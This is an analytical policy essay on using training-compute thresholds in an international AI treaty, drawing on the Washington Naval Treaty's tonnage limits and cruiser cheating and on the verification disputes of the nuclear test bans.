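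Even if compute were held constant, the drift might accelerate. Better methods reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, which could then find still better methods. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled this loop with a fixed number of chips and human staff, and found that progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also omits the need for compute to run experiments and training, which might stop the loop. In its survey, Epoch AI leans towards the view that it would. If it didn't, a threshold that assumed a threefold yearly improvement could become obsolete in months.

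### Keeping a threshold up to date

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. To keep prohibiting the same level of capability, the threshold would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises, and negotiators would have to guess that rate. Over two years, a threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP should fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵ if efficiency doubles each year, to 10²⁴ if it rises tenfold each year, and to 4 × 10²² if it rises fiftyfold each year. All three rates lie within Epoch AI's range.

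Each reduction in the compute limit also makes cheating easier to hide. A site with roughly 10,000 chips, the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. In the same time, 100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Lowering the limit thus preserves the treaty's purpose but reduces the visibility that made compute attractive to regulate.

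Domestic regulators, by contrast, have mostly considered raising their thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to raise the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The AI Act allows for updates but contains no formula for them. When thresholds were new, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explained why they are hard to set. If governments raise the number to follow the frontier, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without oversight, but if they leave it fixed, it covers more and more of the industry. Raising it makes sense for a rule that singles out the most advanced models for scrutiny, because the frontier keeps moving. A treaty against a particular danger has to lower its threshold over time, because systems that pose that danger take less and less compute to build.

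An agreement could also count inference by limiting all the operations that a state's AI chips perform. Inspectors would then no longer have to separate training from generating synthetic data or serving customers, but they would have to monitor every large data centre continuously, including those that handle private conversations and military work. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. The count would also miss most inference on privately owned computers.

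A fixed limit on inference compute would also become looser over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates, from the prices of openly available models, that the algorithmic efficiency of inference improves about threefold a year. At that rate, the same number of operations would do about nine times as much work after two years, even if training stopped altogether.

Limiting research would address the cause of the drift between compute and capability instead of adjusting to it, but much of that research needs little hardware, and inspectors would have to judge what people are working on. The evidence on data makes such limits harder to design. A ban that covered the selection of training text or the design of practice problems would restrict ordinary product work, and one that exempted them might slow progress much less than its drafters hoped.

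The remaining option is to let a technical body revise the rule as evidence arrives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. Epoch AI likewise thinks changing the number alone is probably not enough now that training methods are changing. Such a body could have started counting synthetic data, or given extra weight to reasoning training, without the states negotiating a new treaty.

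A body that revises the threshold would need much more information than a verifier who only checks a total. To choose the metric's weights, its staff would have to know how developers train their models, which is among the things developers most want to hide. A new metric might also require new equipment. Ansari notes that existing rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The parties would have to decide what happens when the body's members disagree. If the old threshold stays in force, a state that benefits from its being outdated can block every revision. A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically unless both sides agree to keep it.

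### Capability tests as the trigger

If the relationship between training compute and capability shifts this much, the parties might prefer to let a capability test trigger restrictions. A test can detect an improvement whatever its source, including better data, training on a stronger model's outputs, or longer reasoning. But test results depend on conditions that don't affect a compute count. The same model performs better with more time and better tools, so a treaty would have to specify how much time and which tools testers must provide.

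No single score would work as a trigger, either. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index and its mathematics index, but Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, which would matter more to a state worried about cyberattacks. The tests would therefore have to target each feared ability separately, which again raises the difficulty of listing dangers in advance.

Ho and colleagues tested whether a combined index could give warning of a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations, on average, when nothing had changed. An alarm with that error rate might justify calling a meeting, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions. The method also needs scores from the newest models, which a government would not supply for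 a secret model.

How far outsiders can trust a test depends on their access to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could they rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The paper is about companies that cooperate with auditors. Between rival states, deception is the main worry, so a trigger based on tests would need assurance that doesn't yet exist.

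Results can also become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. The amount of compute used in a past training run stays the same, even if its significance changes.

For now, a compute count is the better trigger between rivals, because it can work before a model exists and does not depend on the model showing its full ability in tests. Capability tests could still help set the threshold. If evaluators regularly tested declared models trained just below it, they could measure how capable a model the permitted compute can now produce, and the parties could lower the threshold before those models became dangerous. This would not require either side to find the other's secret models. It would fail if a jump in capability like the one from reasoning training made a permitted model dangerous between rounds of tests, so the parties would need to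 set the threshold well below the level they feared.

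## Whether states build around a measured limit: the Washington Naval Treaty

Better training methods would make a compute threshold less restrictive even if every government respected it. Governments might also respond to the threshold by redesigning what they build to get more out of the permitted amount, competing in something the agreement does not count, or lying about the count. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good test of whether states do this, because five rival navies accepted precise limits on the weight of their warships and then designed ships under those limits for more than a decade.

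### What the five powers agreed

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited both rivals, along with France and Italy, to a conference in Washington in November 1921, and opened it by proposing deep cuts in the three largest fleets. The resulting treaty dealt mainly with capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Its main limits, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), were as follows.

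| Kind of ship | Heaviest ship allowed | Largest gun | Total for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | US and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, France and Italy 175,000 each |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons (33,000 for up to two) | 8 inches | US and Britain 135,000 tons each, Japan 81,000, France and Italy 60,000 each |
| Other warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | None |

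The navies feared each other's fighting power, which depended on guns, armour, speed and range. Nobody could measure fighting power directly, but all four add weight, so tonnage was a reasonable proxy. Shipyards calculated a ship's tonnage before building began, and governments could add up a fleet's tonnage and compare it with a rival's.

The last row has no total because the countries could not agree on one. Hughes had wanted to limit every type of ship, but Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers, the fast, medium-sized warships that policed its empire and trade routes. That was far more than the United States or Japan would accept, so the conference limited the size of each cruiser but not the number.

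### Weighing a ship without its fuel

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. That weight changes with the oil and ammunition aboard, so the negotiators had to decide what to count. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains that the American delegates objected to the obvious method, which was to include a fixed fraction of the fuel and supplies. Their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship would have less weight left for guns and armour than an Italian ship of the same tonnage.

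The powers settled on "standard displacement". This was the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores, but "without fuel or reserve feed water [for the boilers] on board", a condition in which no ship ever sailed.

Excluding fuel from a ship's measured weight made the limit fairer but harder to check. A cruiser 630 feet long and 60 feet wide, about the size of Japan's *Mogami*, covers about 26,000 square feet of water, allowing for its tapering ends. A ton of seawater fills 35 cubic feet, so each extra foot the ship sinks means roughly 750 more tons. An observer on the quay could estimate the ship's weight from how deep it sat. But the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition guide, lists 2,400 tons of fuel oil, enough to sink the ship by about three feet. An observer who didn't know how full the tanks were could mistake an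 illegally heavy cruiser for a legal one that had just refuelled.

No inspectors checked the figures. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the agreements made between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any naval treaty had considered an inspection body. The 1922 treaty required governments to tell each other the tonnage, main dimensions and building dates of replacement capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers. For other information, governments apparently relied on naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies, who rarely complained of having too little.

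### Designing up to the limit

The treaty let Britain build two new battleships, and the designers worked hard to keep each within the 35,000-ton limit. In HMS *Nelson*, which entered service in 1927, they put all nine 16-inch guns in three turrets in front of the bridge. Grouping the turrets saved weight because the thickest armour could cover a shorter stretch of hull, but none of the main guns could fire straight behind the ship. The designers saved so much weight that the *Nelson* came out more than 1,000 tons below the limit.

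This was legal optimisation, or getting as much as possible out of the permitted amount. It recovered only part of what the Royal Navy had lost under the treaty, since the navy had ordered battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons shortly before the conference.

Navies also took advantage of how tonnage was counted. Naval Gazing mentions, in a comment under its article, that a navy could leave the liquid-filled spaces of a ship's torpedo protection dry most of the time so that the liquid would not count. The United States went further with the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two unfinished battlecruisers that it converted into aircraft carriers. Its engineers could not make them work at 33,000 tons each. But the treaty allowed navies to add 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to existing ships, and the United States decided that this allowance also covered the conversions. It listed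 the carriers at 33,000 tons, with a note, although the true figure was 36,000.

The maximum size for cruisers quickly became the normal size. The negotiators had taken the 10,000-ton limit from the British *Hawkins* class, among the largest cruisers of the time, and every major navy then wanted "treaty cruisers" of about that weight with 8-inch guns. Designers struggled to fit everything within the limit. France's first two treaty cruisers were "virtually unprotected", according to the website Weapons and Warfare. The American *Pensacola* carried ten 8-inch guns behind thin armour, and its designers had cut so much weight that it came out about 900 tons under the limit.

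### Competition moves to cruisers

Hughes told the conference that the treaty "absolutely ends" the naval race. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow 2022) argues that it only moved the race to classes of ship whose total tonnage was not limited. The paper cites the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who concluded that the treaty ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers and spurred the development of destroyers and submarines. The historian Sadao Asada found that Japan led the world in heavy cruisers during the treaty years and meant them as "substitutes" for the battleships it could not build. Policy writers call this "displacement", meaning that a limit on one activity pushes it elsewhere.

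The powers tried to close the gap at Geneva in 1927, but the conference failed, and France and Italy did not attend. At London in 1930, the three largest navies agreed on separate totals for cruisers with larger and smaller guns. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the figures.

| | Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | Light cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |
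| Britain | 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |

The London treaty also limited destroyers and submarines, and the 1968 study estimates that it brought more than 70 per cent of the three navies' warships under control. It closed a smaller gap too. The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier started at 10,000 tons, so lighter carriers did not count towards any total. The new definition, as given in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covered any ship built to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

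But each new limit gave designers something else to work around. The London treaty exempted warships under 600 tons, and Japan, among others, responded with torpedo boats designed to fit the exemption. France and Italy stayed outside the new cruiser totals. A ship could also comply when it was launched and be ready to exceed the limit later. Japan built the *Mogami* class as light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns but designed the ships so that 8-inch guns could replace them. It made the swap after the treaties expired, and the American guide of 1942 lists the *Mogami* with ten 8-inch guns.

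### False weights

Japan also lied about how heavy these ships were. It declared the *Mogami* at 8,500 tons, but World War II Database, a site run by enthusiasts, gives its standard displacement as 11,169 tons, which is 31 per cent above the declared weight and well over the 10,000-ton limit for any cruiser. Because light cruisers now counted toward a shared tonnage limit, understating each one's weight also left room to build more. If all four ships in the class were as heavy as the *Mogami*, Japan hid about 10,700 tons, more than the declared weight of another cruiser.

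Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide excess weight of perhaps 30 per cent by giving false figures for how deep its ships sat in the water. Beyond that, the cheating would become increasingly obvious. Japan could conceal that a cruiser was overweight, but it could not have passed off a battleship as a cruiser. Even crude monitoring therefore roughly limited how much a government could cheat.

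Italy cheated too. The cruiser *Gorizia* displaced 11,683 tons, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, 17 per cent over the limit. In August 1936 an aviation fuel explosion damaged its bow off Spain, and it went to Gibraltar, a British naval base, for repairs. The blog Last Stand on Zombie Island recounts that British dockyard workers and sailors realised the ship was far too heavy and told their superiors, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome. Britain was then trying to persuade Italy to join a new naval treaty, which may explain the silence. The measurable limit had made the violation easy to recognise, but detection does not deter cheating if the government that detects it chooses to stay silent.

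The 1968 study nevertheless concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. It found no meaningful relationship between inspection and compliance, and gave more weight to whether states had negotiated the terms or had them imposed. The cruisers undermine that reasoning, because a treaty without inspectors will appear to have fewer violations than it does. The United States had also suspected Japan of breaking the separate ban on new fortifications on Japan's Pacific islands, which Americans could seldom visit. The Japanese records examined in the study did not support this suspicion, but it helped convince American officials that Japan would not keep its word.

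Germany, which was not a party to the Washington treaty, both optimised its ships around a limit and falsely declared their tonnage. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. German designers saved weight with diesel engines and welding and gave the *Deutschland* six 11-inch guns, so that it could outgun any cruiser and escape most battleships. The ship still exceeded the limit by about 600 tons, and the later of its two sister ships exceeded 12,000 tons.

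### What the powers gave up and what they built instead

By Michael Krepon's count in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the treaty led the United States to forgo 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, counting existing, unfinished and planned ships. The total, almost 1.8 million tons, was more than the 1.365 million that the three were allowed to keep. Japan alone abandoned fourteen incomplete or projected ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. The treaty also stopped most new battleship building for ten years, and the London treaty added another five.

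Krepon calls this building holiday "a fiction" because the competition continued in heavy cruisers and submarines. The tonnage suggests that this goes too far, since the competition shrank as it moved to other ships. In 1930 the three powers allowed themselves about 435,000 tons of heavy cruisers, roughly a quarter of the capital ship tonnage they had given up. Adding all the light cruisers brings the figure to just under half, and the navies would have built many of those cruisers anyway.

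The treaty's financial savings are harder to estimate, because some of the abandoned ships would never have been finished. Costlow argues that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made. In 1919 Britain had told its forces to assume in their planning that there would be no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately admitted that there was "no chance" of completing his plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Even so, each government could cut more safely when it knew the others were cutting too. Katō's colleagues in Tokyo accepted a lower ratio than they wanted because they expected a far more intense building race if the conference failed.

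Historians disagree about whether the treaty was worth having. Costlow quotes John Maurer, who calls it a serious strategic blunder for Britain and the United States to have tried to preserve the system in the 1930s instead of rearming when it collapsed. Costlow adds that their slow start gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before they could catch up. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, later argued that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had prevented the building of warships. The record supports his claim, since in 1936 the United States still did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942.

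On the other side, John Jordan's book *Warships After Washington* makes a strong case that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all the signatories fairly well, according to the Libertarian Institute's review, *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025). Naval Gazing agrees, and notes that Japan got 60 per cent of the American tonnage with an economy 18 per cent the size of America's. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, takes a middle position, arguing that the treaties failed to end naval rivalry but let Britain give up its supremacy to the United States with very little friction.

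Hall also notes that most of the fleets stayed well below some of their limits for years, because governments expected peace and further reductions. Where a navy was not using its full allowance, the treaty did little directly to restrain or weaken it.

### Why the limits ended in 1936

The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the limits lapsed on the earliest possible date. Japan wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and its delegates walked out of the next conference when the two countries refused.

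Japan left the treaty because it rejected its share, and the cheating on cruisers had little to do with it. The share became a grievance because the number was so clear. According to the 1968 study, the negotiators had not spoken in terms of ratios. The formula 5:5:3 came from unofficial reporting of the conference, but by the 1930s the Japanese public saw it as a declaration of inferiority. A cap on the size of AI training runs would avoid part of this problem, because the same number could apply to everyone. Capping each state's total stock of chips would raise it again, because the United States and China would have to agree on how much each could have.

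Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March 1936 that limited the size of ships but no longer set totals for each fleet. Hall judges that it forbade only what governments would not or could not have done anyway. Japan, which was not bound by any limits, began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 66,000 tons.

### How far tonnage resembles training compute

Like tonnage, training compute is a proxy that a government can calculate before it builds anything. Scher and colleagues chose it for their draft AI agreement because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training. The draft also cites the Washington treaty's list of ships to scrap.

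A compute limit also needs an agreed definition of what counts, as standard displacement was for warships. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that compute thresholds are practical only with clear accounting standards. Neither President Biden's 2023 executive order nor the EU's AI Act made clear whether a developer that builds on an existing model must count the compute that went into that model. Newer laws in California and New York share one threshold and count the compute used for both the original training and fine-tuning, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The naval precedent suggests that developers will put as much effort as they can into whatever the definition leaves out.

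Some AI proposals closely parallel the 1922 cruiser rule, which limited the size of each cruiser but not the total. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify numbers, and they would prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If an agreement contained only such a limit, a state could train any number of models just below it. That might matter less than it did for cruisers, because a state cannot combine ten mediocre models into an excellent one the way it can combine ten cruisers into a fleet. But the state could also keep buying chips and use them for inference, which the limit would not cover. Three of the four proposals therefore restrict processing speed as well, much as the naval treaty limited both tonnage and guns.

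False declarations would probably matter less for compute, if they were no larger than Japan's. An extra 30 per cent of weight can give a cruiser a good deal of armour. Under Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the effect of extra compute, a developer that secretly used 30 per cent more would raise a model's odds of a correct answer by only about 8 per cent, so a model that scored 50 per cent would score about 52. To gain much, a developer would need to hide a run several times the permitted size, but the excess would not be visible from outside, as a ship's extra weight is from how low it sits in the water.

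AI developers can gain far more by optimising within a treaty's limits than warship designers could. The *Nelson*'s designers worked to save a few per cent of its weight, whereas better algorithms can, within a year or two, multiply what a training run achieves with the same compute. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical change, but a compute threshold could be obsolete long before then.

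Warships also took years to build, which made the two-year notice period useful. Naval Gazing reports finding no true battleship that a country began after entering a war and then used in that war. But a state with enough chips could finish a large training run within months of leaving an AI agreement, or even before its notice expired if nobody was monitoring it. AI also has no equivalent of scrapping a ship, because a state can keep a hidden copy of a model it claims to have deleted.

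### Whether AI developers have built to a threshold

There is no public evidence that any developer has sized a model to stay under a legal compute threshold. OpenAI's shift towards post-training is enough to explain why GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns in general terms that the choice of metric may affect how the technology develops, and urges lawmakers to consider this before choosing one.

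The absence of evidence is only slightly reassuring. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders could easily miss a cluster of models just below a threshold. Existing laws also give developers little reason to stay below a threshold, because crossing it brings duties such as reporting and risk assessment rather than a ban. A treaty that prohibited larger runs would give them a much stronger reason, closer to the one naval designers faced.

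Chip makers have already built around a measured limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. The connection speed limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of its restricted A100 chip but connections of only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the US government dropped the connection speed test and restricted the A800 too.

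## What happens when detection sets a treaty's scope: nuclear test bans

The first nuclear test ban, signed in 1963, prohibited all tests except underground ones, which were left out because governments could not agree on how to check for them. This differed from the Washington treaty, which set no total for cruisers because the naval powers could not agree on a number. A 1974 treaty capped the size of underground tests, and a 1996 treaty would ban tests of every size. Seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth, was central to the argument over all three test treaties.

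### Why an underground test could pass for an earthquake

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested mostly in the open air. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 atmospheric explosions between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout, the radioactive dust from these tests, drifted around the world. In 1954 it contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member.

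Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how to monitor a nuclear test ban. They had little trouble with tests in the air or the sea, which give off radioactive debris, radio waves and sound that instruments can detect from far away. A deeply buried explosion may release none of these, so the only sign of it at a distance is shaking in the ground, which earthquakes also cause.

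*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains the one method of telling explosions from earthquakes that the experts accepted. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the first movement should be downward at some stations. But the first wave often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved. Western experts also noted that a government running its own station could reverse the reading by switching a few wires.

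The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). They nevertheless recommended a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts. They expected the network to identify 90 per cent of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest.

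Within months, new American tests seemed to show that the task was much harder. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true figure was about zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more worldwide each year, but later counts found about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's sensitivity and the strength of the seismic waves from a typical explosion.

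American physicists then described a way to cheat. If a state set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the rock would absorb the blast without breaking, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. Seismologists call this decoupling. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money inventing ways around it. Later work put the reduction at a factor of about 70 for low-frequency waves and only 7 to 10 for high-frequency ones. The cavity also proved difficult to build. One American project budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a test of just 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started digging the cavity.

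Seismologists found a better way to identify explosions just too late for the negotiators. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally large waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong. Seismologists were establishing this in 1963. By the late 1960s, their methods met the standard the United States had wanted when it signed the first treaty, although nobody had built the 170 posts.

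### Three inspections or seven

As long as some events remained unexplained, the United States wanted inspectors to visit a number of them each year. The two sides' positions on visits to Soviet territory changed as follows.

| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Mid-1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
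| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

According to Burr and Montford, President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how inspectors would work. Daley points out that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert. Each number was a judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

A rough calculation shows why science could not settle how many inspections were needed. American officials estimated in 1962 that 10 to 15 larger events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. If there were 12 such events plus one secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, three inspections would have a 23 per cent chance of finding the test and seven would have a 54 per cent chance. The earlier two-state example, with its invented payoffs, required a 50 per cent chance of detection for deterrence,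 so seven inspections would be enough and three would not. But if a useful secret programme needed three tests a year, three inspections would have a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one. The right number of inspections depended on how many tests a cheat would need and how much a government would mind being caught.

The inspectors might also have gone to the wrong place. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device in a salt formation in New Mexico, and seismologists tried to locate it. Their estimate was so far off that the test lay outside the 200 square kilometres that the Soviet Union had proposed to open around each suspicious event. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. Under the Soviet rules, an event at 130 kilometres would have counted as an earthquake.

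The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected to the visits themselves. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His concern had some basis, since President Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Coe and Vaynman describe this difficulty, in which a visit reveals more than whether a state is complying.

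Meanwhile, the three powers had stopped testing without any agreed verification. The moratorium began in late 1958 and lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 (CNA, *Working with the Adversary*, 2023). Richards and Zavales judge that it had clearly been preparing the new series for some time. The American laboratories were unprepared because their government had not even let them buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation to test.

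### What the 1963 treaty stopped

In 1959, Eisenhower proposed banning only the tests that both sides could police, those in the sea and the lower atmosphere. Khrushchev rejected the idea because the United States would continue testing underground and in space. By July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and another failure to agree on inspections, he accepted a similar ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also banned any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, so that states could not cover a bomb with a little earth and call the test underground. The treaty provided for no inspectors or monitoring network because each government expected to detect violations itself.

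The treaty, which had five short articles, greatly reduced fallout. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the air, but both eventually stopped, and China conducted the last atmospheric test in 1980. Burr and Montford cite a study in which two US health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. On that evidence, ending most atmospheric testing was a large benefit.

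The partial test ban did not reduce the number of tests. There were 231 atmospheric explosions from 1953 to 1958, or about 38 a year. In the three decades after the talks on a full ban failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about 50 a year. The comparison is loose because the later period includes more countries, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, also found no decline in testing after the treaties.

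Part of the reason was that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in the Senate on several conditions, including an extensive programme of underground tests. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the Chiefs' support had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

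### The 150-kiloton limit and the wrong curve

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. To check compliance from abroad, each side had to estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it released, from the size of its seismic waves.

Seismologists express the size of the waves as a magnitude, m, on a scale where each whole step means a tenfold increase in amplitude. The relationship with the yield Y, in kilotons, has the form

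m = a + b log Y

where the logarithm is to base 10. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and they depend on the rock. Most of the published yields came from the American test site in Nevada. The Earth's upper mantle is unusually hot there and absorbs much of the energy of the waves, whereas the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and hard, and transmits them strongly. Richards and Zavales give these values from the seismological literature:

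Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, a yield of about 467 kilotons. The test would seem to be about three times the legal limit.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, report that studies had demonstrated this bias by the early 1970s, before the treaty. The US government did not accept it until 1977, and then subtracted only 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes, although the evidence already supported at least 0.4. In the example, the smaller correction would still put the legal test's estimated yield at about 264 kilotons, while a correction of 0.4 would put it at 150.

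In the 1980s the Reagan administration declared several Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty. Some critics thought the 1977 correction was too generous. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had changed the calculation to avoid challenging Moscow, so that tests once estimated at around 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. Evernden and Marsh thought the same correction was too small and had led to the charges of cheating.

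Evernden and Marsh compared the magnitudes with a separate estimate from surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects, and the two agreed only after a correction of about 0.45 for Kazakhstan. Later evidence supports them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, but the same methods put roughly as many American tests over the limit. Random error would produce this result if both countries often tested close to the limit. After refining the estimates, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, put the largest Soviet test under the treaty at about 170 kilotons, which was too close to 150 to show a violation.

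More measurements could not have corrected the original mistake. If a single method gives the yield to within a factor of two, averaging three independent methods narrows that to a factor of about 1.5. But if all three rely on the same wrong assumption about the rock, averaging will not remove the error. A verifier who estimates the size of an AI training run from the number of chips and the hours they worked has a similar problem. The verifier has to assume how many useful operations each chip performed, and if a rival's engineers get twice that many, every estimate will be half the true figure.

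The geology also means that a single magnitude limit would have restricted the two countries unequally. In 1960 both were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, though they never completed the agreement. By the later formulas, that limit would have allowed tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. Stating the limit in kilotons was fairer, but the parties then had to agree on how to convert measured magnitudes into kilotons.

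### What states did under the limit

The treaty's limit was to take effect in March 1976, almost two years after signature. The Soviet Union used the interval to set off several explosions of 500 kilotons or more in the Arctic, and the United States also carried out a burst of large tests. All three nuclear powers in the Geneva talks had similarly rushed to test before the 1958 moratorium. An AI agreement that announced a cap on training runs well in advance could set off a similar rush.

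Afterwards many tests fell just under the limit, much as many treaty cruisers had been built to the maximum size. Sykes found a cluster of Soviet tests near 138 kilotons and cited a similar American peak, which arose partly because designers tested large weapons at reduced power.

Reduced-power tests were useful because a thermonuclear weapon depends on its first stage, the primary, whose explosion sets off a much larger second stage. Evernden and Marsh estimate that primaries yield 10 to 30 kilotons at most, and they quote a senior Pentagon official who said that testing the primary gave reasonable assurance that the whole weapon would work. The treaty limited the size of explosions but still let designers test the part they most needed to test. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the test treaties had not prevented the development of new warheads.

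The difficulty of detecting tests cannot explain why the limit was so high. By 1988 seismologists could monitor a ban on tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence, even from outside the Soviet Union. A 10-kiloton limit would have prevented some full-power tests of primaries. The governments chose a limit they could largely accept, then disputed for years whether they could verify even that limit.

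### Measuring each other's explosions

The United States observed the 1974 treaty but declined to ratify it, partly because of doubts about the yields of Soviet tests. To address those doubts, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Each side exploded a device of between 100 and 150 kilotons on its own territory while scientists from the other side measured the explosion on site.

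The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. The engineers then calculate the yield from the shock wave's speed and the properties of the rock. The official results remained secret, but Sykes cites a press report that for the Soviet explosion the American and Soviet teams measured 115 and 122 kilotons, a difference of 6 per cent.

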